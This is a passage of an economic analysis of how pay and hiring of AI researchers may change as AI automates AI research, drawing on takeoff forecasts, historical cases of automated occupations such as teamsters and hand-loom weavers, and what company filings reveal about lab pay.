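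The premium can also collapse while the race is still close, because a hire saves no time if an AI system would have made the same choices. In the example of the ten experiments, an AI that got insights from two would make another very good researcher worthless to the lab, but the star would still have an advantage. An AI that got insights from three would remove the star's premium too, however large the prize. A fall in star pay could therefore mean either that one lab had pulled far ahead or that AI had caught up with the stars. The second explanation would be more likely if several labs still had equally good models when pay fell.

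### How much winning is worth

The $1 trillion prize is an assumption, and evidence from the current market suggests an advantage may not last. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. The median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96 per cent within a year. A company's advantage lasts longer than that of any one model, but the capability lead a company gains from a release still shrinks by about 40 to 50 per cent a year.

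Suppose winning brings in $100 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that income is worth $1 trillion if it lasts forever. If it instead shrinks by 45 per cent a year, it is worth only about $140 billion, and the hire worth $100 million in the first case is worth $14 million. This calculation may be too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues found that the extra revenue a company gains from a lead did not measurably decline within a year, and a lab that entered a takeoff first might extend its lead.

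Labs bid according to what they believe the prize is worth, so the lab that most overestimates it may well make the highest offer. Those beliefs can also change quickly. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that chief executives' pay closely tracks the value of their companies. Between 2007 and 2009, average company value fell by 17 per cent and chief executives' pay by 28 per cent. Over the next two years, company value rose by 19 per cent and pay by 22 per cent. Star researchers' pay could similarly drop when AI companies lose value, even if what AI can do has not changed.

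### Bidding without faster research

Even if a lab values a hire correctly, research as a whole may gain little, because the hire improves the lab's chance of winning by reducing its rivals' chances. If three evenly matched labs each pay $100 million for an equally good researcher, each has the same chance of winning as before. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency trading, in which firms spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no social benefit. In Gan's calibration, about 91% of what a lab gains by finishing a month sooner comes from reducing its rivals' chances of winning, and the rest comes from getting its income earlier.

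Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that labs invest too little in AI development. When a lab improves its model, its rivals lose profit, but that loss is only about three quarters as large as the benefits its customers receive without paying for them. This comparison leaves out the risk of catastrophe, which is central to Gan's model. It also concerns spending that produces better models, whereas hiring a researcher from another lab does not add to the total number of researchers. A bidding war over a fixed group of top researchers can therefore raise pay enormously without speeding up AI research.

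### Pay gaps and ability gaps

A star may earn more for reasons other than ability, such as knowing a rival's trade secrets. But even if pay depended only on ability, the superstar effect would make it exaggerate differences in ability. In the apple-picking example, a 10 per cent greater reach made one researcher worth 20 times as much as another. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler 2005) points out that economists still disagree about how success relates to talent in the arts, where the theory began. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure ability in AI research directly, since existing tests use small, isolated tasks instead of large projects that require a lot of coordination.

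A lab would gain more from simulating its best researcher if that researcher is much better than average. If a star earns 100 times as much as an average researcher because the star is 100 times as productive, simulating the star would speed up research far more than simulating the average researcher. But if the star gets insights from three experiments in ten and others get them from two, a simulated star would produce only 1.5 times as many insights as a simulated average researcher using the same chips. Thousands of copies might not add much, because they would tend to have the same ideas and would compete for the same chips. However, Epoch AI doubts that the case for an intelligence explosion depends heavily on this point.

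If stars are only slightly more able than very good researchers, AI that matches very good researchers would also need little further improvement to match stars. Labs might then stop hiring most researchers and bid up the pay of a few, but soon have no reason to pay those few a premium. If the ability gap is large, stars could stay expensive for years after labs stopped hiring most other researchers.

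## Human researchers in takeoff models and forecasts

How long AI researchers stay highly paid depends on how quickly AI improves once it starts doing their work. Forecasters have built several models of this process, which differ in what humans contribute and when those contributions stop mattering. The forecasters wanted to predict AI progress and wrote little about hiring or pay, so most of the job-market consequences described here are inferences.

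### Researchers as a quantity of effort

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy first estimates how much compute would have been needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can readily do practically all cognitive tasks, with 2020 algorithms. Davidson then splits research on chips and AI software into many tasks and estimates how much AI must improve to go from automating 20 per cent of them to all of them. People do the rest. Davidson's settings put AGI in 2040, but compute and algorithms have since advanced faster than the report assumed. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that updated inputs move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model treats research the same way, adds feedback from the wider economy, and reaches AGI in 2034 with its median settings. In both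 Davidson's model and GATE, the remaining human tasks should become more valuable until AI can do them too, as in the task model of wages.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, examines whether software would improve faster and faster without more chips once AI can do all AI research. Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, which they measure by the number of human researchers. Software has probably improved faster, which in their model implies that progress would accelerate.

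This model uses human researchers mainly as historical data. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after full automation, labs could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If a lab had 1,000 human researchers and 100,000 equally good AI copies, hiring one more person would increase its workforce by about 0.001%. The lab would have no reason to pay that person more than it costs to run a copy.

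Davidson has since published a similar analysis with Houlden, and a 2026 paper with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek that treats AI as one sector in an economy-wide feedback loop. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the earlier of these models add all researchers into a single total. If quantity can always replace quality, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A model built this way has no bottleneck tasks or superstar effect, so it can't explain why labs pay a few people so much.

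### Coders first, then researchers

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to their scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) treat coding and choosing experiments as separate skills. They assume that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. With 5 per cent of its compute budget, a lab could then run 30 times as many coding agents as it has researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the lab's best coder. They estimate that software progress would be only five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and elite human scientists would still have to choose them. These scientists would also manage large teams of agents. In the median case, a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do the scientists' work as well, arrives about four months after the superhuman coder.

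Under this definition, a lab with 2,000 researchers and $50 billion of compute (about what OpenAI has committed to for 2026) would get the work of 1.8 million top coders for $2.5 billion, or about $1,400 a year each. No lab would pay a person more than that for coding alone. The scientists directing the agents would become more valuable, but only for about four months, so an outsider who checked pay once a year could miss that period entirely.

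The AI Futures Model, which replaced this forecast in December 2025, has the same order of events. An Automated Coder replaces a lab's entire coding staff, and later a Superhuman AI Researcher makes all its human researchers obsolete. The two differ in research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the model, AI replaces the researchers with the weakest taste first and the best researchers last. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the best researchers' taste was about four times the median researcher's. If that estimate is right, much of the more than tenfold pay gap between star researchers and most of their colleagues must come from the size of the market or the race between labs.

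The August update also included a simple way to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders at the leading labs twice as fast, which is a gain of 1 if the gain is the speed-up minus 1. He expected the gain to double every five months and the Automated Coder to correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. The starting figure is uncertain, since Kokotajlo thought the speed-up could be as low as 1.04.

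### Whom a lab would rather lose

The AI Futures Project now defines both milestones by a hypothetical choice. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when the leading lab would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For the Superhuman AI Researcher, the choice is roughly between AI researchers alone and the world's best human researchers without any AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

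A lab can keep both its researchers and its AI, so neither milestone has to lead to dismissals. Suppose AI alone would produce 100 units of research a year, people alone 60, and the two together 200. The lab would rather lose its people than its AI, but firing them would still halve its output. Pay and headcount could both be rising when the lab reached the milestone. The researchers would lose some bargaining power as a group, because a mass walkout would no longer stop the lab's research.

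In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

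### Staff growth as an assumption

Thomas Kwa built a smaller model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Research output in this model is

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is the number of human researchers, f the share of tasks that AI does, C the amount of compute, and α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. Since f approaches 1 but never reaches it, people never drop out completely.

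Kwa assumes, rather than predicts, that the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10 per cent a year. Hiring in the model therefore slows just as automation advances, but AI does not cause the slowdown.

The formula has implications for pay, though Kwa does not draw them. At an α of 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, raising the share of tasks done by AI from 50 to 99 per cent lets each person cover 50 times as many projects. Research output and the value of one more researcher rise only 2.2 times, because compute does not grow with the number of projects. If labs pay for researchers and compute according to what each adds, researchers receive a constant share of the research budget, between 12 and 35 per cent on Kwa's assumptions. A lab whose budget grew by 50 per cent a year while its staff grew by 10 per cent would then raise average pay by 36 per cent a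 year. It would seem to be replacing people with AI and paying the rest more, even though researchers' share of its spending had not changed.

### A shrinking human-only share

Tadepalli's model distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. The human-only share is the share of tasks that AI cannot do.

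Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates how fast this share is shrinking from the length of tasks. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. How much work remains for people then depends on how much research consists of long tasks. If long tasks become rarer at a steady rate as length increases, the human-only share is

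1 − α = F₀ × (h / h₀)^(−k)

In this formula, α is the share of tasks that AI can do (not Kwa's α), h is the time horizon, and F₀ is the share of work in tasks longer than a reference length h₀. A higher k means long tasks are rarer. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from 96 of METR's test tasks, so each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60 per cent of the remaining work that only humans can do.

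Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. If compute were fixed, the human-only share would shrink each year to about 31 per cent of its size the year before. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, half of its research work is human-only, and its AI does as much work as 10,000 researchers. The lab adds no staff or chips, and both trends continue at the same rate. Human and AI tasks are complements, with Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

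| Year | Human-only share of tasks | AI work, in researcher-equivalents | Research output (start = 1) | Value of one more researcher (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 25,000 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5% | 63,000 | 14 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 158,000 | 37 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 396,000 | 93 | 0.8 |

The last column follows from Tadepalli's model if each unit of research keeps the same value to the lab, though Tadepalli does not calculate it. An extra researcher is worth twice as much after one year as at the start, but after four years is worth less than at the start, even though people still do tasks that AI cannot. The value falls for the same reason as in Korinek and Suh's model, where people crowd into the remaining tasks until labor is no longer scarce.

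The size of the rise therefore depends on how fast AI becomes more efficient. Tadepalli's 2.5-fold figure is an average of several estimates. The estimate closest to the quantity used in the model is 3.2-fold, based on the falling price of running AI models. With that figure, the value of an extra researcher would level off at about four times its starting value instead of falling. With either figure, faster research would speed up both trends, so the changes would come sooner than the table shows.

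Efficiency also largely decides whether AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people. For that to happen, each doubling of research effort must more than double both efficiency and the most research that people could support if AI work were unlimited. Tadepalli's central estimates are that each doubling of effort produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency and 3.45 doublings of that limit. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of a takeoff. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and including it could make extra researchers lose their value sooner.

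This kind of estimate would be too high if labs slowed hiring because AI was doing the work. Tadepalli, like Eth and Davidson, measures past research effort by headcount, and gets 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86 (both in logarithms). If staff growth fell to 0.2 and efficiency growth stayed the same, the calculation would give 4.6. Research would seem to have become far more productive per unit of effort, but only because the calculation left out the AI's effort.

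### The story and the stated expectations

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, also describes the job market. In it, junior software engineers are struggling to find work by late 2026, while people who can manage teams of AI agents earn a great deal. By mid-2027, most staff at the fictional leading lab can no longer contribute much, though its best researchers still can.

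OpenAI's description of its researchers' work suggests that the prediction about managing agents had largely come true inside labs by late 2026. The smaller junior share at Anthropic is weak evidence about junior engineers elsewhere, for whom payroll studies are a better test. The prediction that most lab staff would become redundant is for 2027, so it has not yet failed. Before automation, the trend was strongly in the other direction, with staff at leading labs more than doubling each year after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, by the estimates Tadepalli uses.

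Assessments of the AI 2027 scenario's timing have changed repeatedly. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A few months later, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the pace was estimated at 70 to 90 per cent. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

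In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human help, and a 30 per cent chance for 2027. He thought AI could already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but had not yet shown the creativity that some research needs. He also expected a "capital-heavy, human-light economy", in which companies gain more and more from spending on AI instead of on people. That implies fewer staff for a given amount of spending, though not necessarily lower pay for those who remain.

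For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described AI moving from helping with coding to doing its own research. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Six raised the loss of human relevance or employment as a concern. One professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means". A former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that ratio, a lab would replace people wherever AI could do the whole job. But only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the academics were more sceptical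 of explosive growth than the lab researchers, so the interviews don't show how common these views are.

### Adding pay and hiring costs

Most of these models fix the number of researchers or take it as given, so they cannot show whether labs would respond to AI by hiring more people or paying them more. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie 2026) lets the size of an academic team change but holds the cost of each member fixed. In its model, the productivity effect makes the team grow at first, and the displacement effect can shrink it later.

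In Fourie's benchmark case, AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. If AI can eventually do every task except the leader's, the number of team members other than the leader grows to about 6.5 times its starting level by the time AI does 93 per cent of the tasks. It falls to 2.5 times the starting level at 99 per cent, and at 100 per cent only the leader remains. If AI costs more than 60 per cent as much as a person, the team never grows. Fourie found no detectable effect of AI on team size up to 2025, before most researchers had adopted coding agents.

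Because experienced researchers are scarce, much of the extra demand at labs would raise pay rather than hiring, and higher pay would make labs stop expanding earlier than in Fourie's model. The size of the pay increase would also depend on bargaining, as it does for star researchers.

Hiring costs would make the freeze start earlier. Suppose a lab takes three months to recruit a researcher, who needs three more to become useful. Recruiting and training cost the lab $500,000, and the researcher's work is then worth $100,000 a month more than their pay. The lab needs five months of that work to recover the cost, so it should stop opening vacancies 11 months before it expects AI to make researchers obsolete. Headcount would level off while existing staff were still valuable and perhaps still getting raises.

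Uncertainty about when AI will be able to train its successor makes hiring more attractive. A lab that shared Clark's forecast would think it might need people for years. If it began recruiting someone at the start of 2027, it could expect about 21 useful months over the next four years, worth $2.1 million, even if researchers became worthless as soon as AI could train its successor. A lab that was sure this would happen in mid-2027 would expect no useful months. If labs kept hiring experienced researchers in 2027, that would therefore suggest that they did not share the AI Futures Project's forecast, or that they valued even a few months of a researcher's work very highly.

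## Historical evidence: pay and employment in occupations about to be automated

A lab that expects AI to do its research may stop recruiting, and a student who expects the same may decide not to become a researcher. If enough students make that choice, researchers become scarce and their pay rises, even if AI has not yet made them more productive. Economists have found some evidence of this effect in occupations that were later automated. In other occupations, pay rose before automation because machines had made the workers more valuable.

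### Extra pay for a risky occupation

*Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) models an occupation that a new technology may suddenly make obsolete at an unknown date. People in the model choose an occupation when young and work for two periods, first young and then old. In the simplest version, they can never leave their occupation. The fewer people work in the occupation, the more each of them earns.

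At first nobody expects any change. In the next stage, "anticipatory dread", demand for the work has the same chance of collapsing in every period. Young people avoid the occupation until pay has risen enough to make up for the risk of being stuck in a job that few employers need. This extra pay is the obsolescence rent. When demand collapses, pay immediately falls to its lowest point, below its original level, while the occupation still has too many workers. Employment falls when people see the threat and again when demand collapses.

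Suppose a safe job pays $100,000 a year throughout a career, while a threatened job has a 30 per cent chance of paying only $50,000 a year in the second half. If we ignore interest, a young person will choose the threatened job only if it pays about $109,000 a year while demand holds up. The extra $9,000 or so is the obsolescence rent. An older worker who switches to the threatened job halfway through a career, after seeing that demand has held up, gets the rent without the risk. The model therefore predicts that some older workers will switch into the threatened job while young people stay away.

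The rent depends on how hard it is to leave the risky job. If everyone could return to the safe job as soon as demand collapsed, nobody would need compensation for the risk, and the rent would be zero.

### Teamsters and motor trucks

The main test of the model concerns American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. In 1910 the United States had about 10,000 registered trucks. The First World War showed how useful trucks were, and by 1920 there were more than a million. Cavounidis and colleagues place the stage of dread in the 1910s and the collapse in demand around 1919. The number of teamsters fell from 422,000 in 1910 to 351,000 in 1920 and 178,000 in 1930.

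They used union wage scales in five cities to compare teamsters' pay with that of carpenters, painters and other trades that had once earned about the same. Relative to those trades, teamsters' pay started to rise in 1917 and by 1919 was 8.1 per cent above its 1913–16 level. It then fell 19.8 per cent in one year.

The study followed individual men from one census to the next to see how the changes differed by age. Men who were 20 in 1910 were about 66 per cent as likely to become teamsters over the next decade as men of that age had been ten years earlier. Those who were already teamsters were about 80 per cent as likely to stay as their counterparts ten years earlier. The oldest men became more likely both to enter and to stay. The pattern was much weaker among general labourers, the group with which teamsters most often exchanged workers.

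The evidence on age is more convincing than that on pay. The rise in pay was only marginally significant, and it came during and just after a war that may have increased demand for haulage. Cavounidis and colleagues reply that railway freight was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919, but railway freight is only an indirect measure of demand for wagons within cities. The estimated rise could also be too low, because the threat was already visible by 1913, when the pay data begin, and pay may already have included some obsolescence rent.

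### Dressmakers, computers and truckers

The workforce of American dressmakers and milliners (makers of women's hats) aged in a similar way, according to Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2023) in the first version of the paper. Their number rose from 409,000 in 1900 to 435,000 in 1910, then fell to 235,000 by 1920 as factory-made clothes replaced their work. Between 1900 and 1910, the share of employed 25-year-old women in these trades fell from 8.6 to 5.0 per cent, while among employed women over 55 it fell only from 5.3 to 4.8 per cent. There are no consistent pay data to show whether dressmakers earned an obsolescence rent. The two trades also grew slightly between 1900 and 1910, when the model predicts they should have shrunk.

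The 2024 version adds a test that does not depend on knowing which occupations disappeared. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations by 2030. Cavounidis and colleagues compared these estimates with changes in employment and earnings in 301 large US occupations between 2005 and 2019. In an occupation with a 100 per cent risk, employment grew about 3.5 percentage points a year more slowly than in one with no risk, but weekly earnings grew faster, by about 5 per cent over the whole period.

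Computers might already have been replacing people in some of those occupations, so the researchers repeated the test on 152 occupations that had grown until 2013 and had not shrunk much afterwards. In this group, the difference in earnings growth was about 3 per cent over 14 years, and the average age rose by about nine months more in the riskiest occupations. After adjusting for workers' age, education and other characteristics, the earnings difference was not statistically significant over the full period, but it remained significant for 2013–19. Autor and Thompson's theory would also predict fewer workers and higher pay if computers had taken over the simpler parts of these jobs, even if no one feared future automation.

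Truck drivers may now be in the same position as the teamsters they replaced. In 2021 their industry association reported a historic shortage of drivers and large pay increases. Cavounidis and colleagues found that the trends in truckers' pay and employment depended on which data they used, but the trend in age was clearer. Between 2005–06 and 2015–18, men aged 30 to 45 became less likely to enter trucking, relative to similar occupations, and many older men became more likely to. The likelihood hardly changed for men under 30, although in theory they have the most to lose. The researchers remark that self-driving trucks seem to have been "five years away" for a decade. If fear of self-driving trucks has raised drivers' pay, the increase gave little indication of when the trucks would arrive.

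### Hand-loom weavers

British hand-loom weavers became well paid because another part of their industry had been mechanised. From the 1770s machines took over spinning cotton into yarn, and manufacturers needed far more weavers to turn the cheap yarn into cloth. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 184,000 in 1806. Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 per cent as much as a building labourer, but between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned about a third more than a labourer. Automating spinning had made weaving a bottleneck, as in the ten-task example.

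Pay then fell long before employment did. Weavers' weekly earnings fell by almost 60 per cent between 1806 and 1820, from 240 pence to 99, and were down to 75 pence by 1830, according to figures in Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Yet the number of weavers grew to 240,000 by 1820 and was still 227,000 in 1832. By 1850 only 43,000 were left, and power looms wove about 95 per cent of the cloth. In 1820 power looms had woven only about a tenth of it, so they probably do not explain all of the early fall in pay. Weaving was easy to learn, and thousands of people had joined the trade during the boom.

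Allen argues that the high pay of the boom years helped bring about the power loom. William Horrocks's loom of 1802 averaged 35 picks a minute (a pick is one pass of the thread across the cloth), compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. But it could run longer each day, and the women who operated it earned less than hand weavers. Allen calculates that, with a machine to prepare the yarn, a power loom needed only 33 picks a minute to compete at the prices of the boom. If weavers had still earned 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, it would have needed about 70, a speed that power looms did not reach until around 1820. In Ireland, where wages were lower, linen weavers kept their hand looms until pay rose in the 1850s.

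High pay could speed up the automation of AI research in the same way, because even an expensive AI system can cost less than the researcher it replaces. The effect may be smaller than it was in weaving, since labs would build better models for their customers even if researchers' pay were low.

### Telephone operators and bank tellers

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, the main US telephone company, converted over half the country's network to dial equipment, usually one city or exchange at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city converted. These losses were not visible in the telephone industry's total number of operators, which rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in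 1930 because telephone use was growing and most exchanges were still manual.

Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would lose almost four fifths of its operators in three years without dismissing anyone. Even so, ten years after the conversion, existing operators in converted cities were less likely than similar women to have a job, and those who had one tended to work in lower-paying occupations. Younger women who entered the labour market after the conversion found other work, especially as secretaries and in food service, and their employment rate did not fall.

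The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which required more experience. White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 made up 72 per cent of the industry's operators in 1910 and 28 per cent in 1940. The workforce aged at least partly because AT&T needed fewer beginners, so an ageing workforce does not always mean young people are afraid to join.

Automation was also slow. Inventors had built automatic switches by the early 1890s, but AT&T did not convert the last of its telephones to dial service until 1978. In a separate study, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that almost everything else the company did depended on the operators, so it had to reorganise the work around the new equipment. AI labs may be similarly slow to automate a task that AI can already do if many other parts of their research depend on it.

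Automation and bank teller employment coexisted for decades. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines reduced the number of tellers in an average urban US branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches grew by 43 per cent. Together these changes imply about 7 per cent fewer tellers in urban branches, compared with 35 per cent fewer if the number of branches had stayed the same. The remaining tellers spent more of their time on selling and on relationships with customers, work that cash machines had made more valuable. Teller numbers have fallen since then, as online banking has given customers less reason to visit a branch.

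### Why pay is rising

Teamsters' pay rose because young men avoided the job, whereas weavers' pay rose because their work became more valuable and employers wanted more of them. The difference shows in employment, which fell by 17 per cent for teamsters in the decade before their pay collapsed and grew fivefold for weavers during their boom.

The automation of junior tasks is harder to distinguish from fear of obsolescence, because both can produce a smaller, older and better-paid workforce. In theory, the two should affect beginners differently.

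| What an outsider might observe | Young people stay away | The remaining work becomes more valuable | AI takes over junior tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of experienced workers | Rises | Rises | Rises if they remain scarce |
| Pay offered to beginners | Rises | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
| Applicants per junior vacancy | Fall | Could rise or fall | Rise |
| Number of workers | Falls | Rises if newcomers can qualify | Falls unless demand for research grows a lot |
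| Average age | Rises | Falls if newcomers are young | Rises |

Employers have to offer beginners more if young people are staying away, but have no reason to raise starting salaries if they no longer need beginners, because many applicants then compete for each post. The growing seniority of Anthropic's technical staff fits either explanation, as would a fall in the number of young software workers. Older outsiders moving into an occupation would point more towards an obsolescence rent, but labs might also recruit older people because they want more experience.

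The two causes can also reinforce each other. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models an economy in which automating junior tasks shifts earnings to later in life. Careers that depend on long experience then become less attractive, so fewer people start them and experienced workers eventually become scarce. If that happened in AI research, senior pay could rise because fewer students had entered the field years earlier, even if AI had not made senior researchers any more productive.

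### What carries over to AI researchers

The weavers' boom attracted thousands of newcomers, who later competed for less work. Because AI researchers take years to train, a similar boom in AI research would at first raise pay more and headcount less. The evidence is also harder to interpret because there are so few researchers. Cavounidis and colleagues could follow thousands of teamsters of each age, but a single lab might hire only a few researchers over 50 in a year.

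Researchers can also change jobs easily, which should keep the obsolescence rent small. Someone who already has the skills can join a lab for two years, earn a high salary and then return to a university or a software company. For them, as for the oldest teamsters, high pay is worth having even if it will not last. A student deciding whether to start a doctorate faces much more risk. A five-year doctorate begun in autumn 2027 would end in 2032, four years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Fear of obsolescence should therefore reduce applications to doctoral programmes before it makes experienced researchers harder to hire. Being able to change jobs would protect researchers less if AI that could do AI research could also do the jobs they might move to.

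Pay in shares also changes the calculation. Unlike teamsters, who had no stake in the companies that made trucks, a lab's researchers own part of the company that may replace them. Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $1 million a year and holds shares worth $5 million. If the lab automates its research and the shares triple in value, the researcher loses the job but gains $10 million, or ten years' salary. The researcher would not need extra pay to accept the risk of obsolescence, and might even accept less to join the lab most likely to succeed. But if another lab automates its research first, the researcher could lose both the job and most of the value of the shares, and so might demand more pay for taking that risk.

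Unlike the workers in the historical cases, AI researchers are building their own replacement. Labs need researchers to automate research, so the attempt increases demand for them while it lasts. Researchers also have better information about when automation might succeed than teamsters had about trucks, so their career choices should be more informative. However, people who expect AI to replace them soon may still join a lab for the shares or to influence how it happens.

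The historical changes were much slower than the takeoffs in some forecasts. The weavers' boom lasted about 25 years, and the teamsters' stage of dread lasted about nine. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected only four months between the automation of coding and the automation of the scientists' work. Few students could change their plans in that time, so an obsolescence rent could develop only if people had anticipated the change years earlier.

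### Occupations that machines did not take over

Most of these cases are in the historical record because automation arrived, so they can show how pay behaved before an occupation declined, but not how often pay behaved similarly without automation following. Suppose 5 occupations in 100 are about to be automated, and 4 of those 5 have rising pay and an ageing workforce. If 19 of the other 95 also have both, for reasons such as a temporary shortage of trained people, then only 4 of the 23 occupations with both signs, or about 17 per cent, are about to be automated.

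The test based on Frey and Osborne's estimates partly avoids this problem, because it selected occupations by a forecast instead of by what happened later. In that test, pay differed by only a few per cent over 14 years. The teamsters' rise was about 8 per cent. If obsolescence rents in AI research are of a similar size, they explain little of the pay gap between star researchers and their colleagues, and an outsider would be unlikely to detect them, because pay also depends on the value of a lab's shares.

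## What outsiders can observe about lab hiring and pay

To detect a pay rise like the teamsters' 8 per cent, an outsider would need to know what similar researchers at a lab earned in two different years. No frontier lab publishes that, so outsiders rely on figures for whole companies, single countries, job vacancies or a few famous people.

### Company accounts

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic first filed publicly on 26 October 2026, with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A week later it added its costs up to the end of September, so the figures were only about a month old. The figures cover all of its roughly 5,300 employees, including sales and legal staff, and reporters had only the company-wide total.

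Shares made up $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.7 billion employee bill for one quarter, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes came to about $38,000 per employee per month. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) calculates an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month from the full total, including shares. The usual mistake is to call this average pay, and *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) describes it as wages in its headline.

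The calculation also uses the number of employees at the end of the quarter, which is higher than the quarter's average for a growing company. If Anthropic had started the quarter with 4,500 people, the average would have been 4,900 and the monthly cost about $116,000 per person. Listed companies need to report their number of employees only once a year, so a hiring freeze could go unreported for months. Alphabet's filings show even less about Google DeepMind, because they count its researchers among the employees of the whole group.

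British accounts cover a single legal company. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's UK company had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each. Private companies in Britain have nine months after the end of their financial year to file, so people reading the report in October were learning about a period centred 15 months earlier. A small office may also have an unusual mix of staff, so its average cost per employee may not apply to the rest of the lab.

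Google DeepMind's UK company files accounts too, and they cover a large share of the lab's staff because it started in London. That share may be shrinking. Google is moving its AI leadership to California and some London staff are leaving, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). If 200 of 2,000 London staff moved to California, the UK accounts would show a 10 per cent fall in staff even though the lab's total headcount hadn't changed.

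OpenAI's early tax returns are a rare public record of what a lab paid named researchers. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits must disclose what they pay their best-paid employees. In 2016 it paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, about $1.9 million and Ian Goodfellow, another well-known researcher, more than $800,000. Goodfellow had joined in March, so his figure understates his annual rate of pay. The public learned these figures only in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company to employ most of its staff, and the returns stopped being a useful record of researchers' pay.

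### Visa filings and job advertisements

An American employer must tell the Department of Labor the job title, place of work and wage before hiring a foreign professional on an H-1B visa. The department publishes these filings every quarter. The wage usually excludes shares, which can be most of a researcher's pay. The filings also leave out citizens, permanent residents and the many prominent researchers who come on O-1 visas, which are for people of extraordinary ability.

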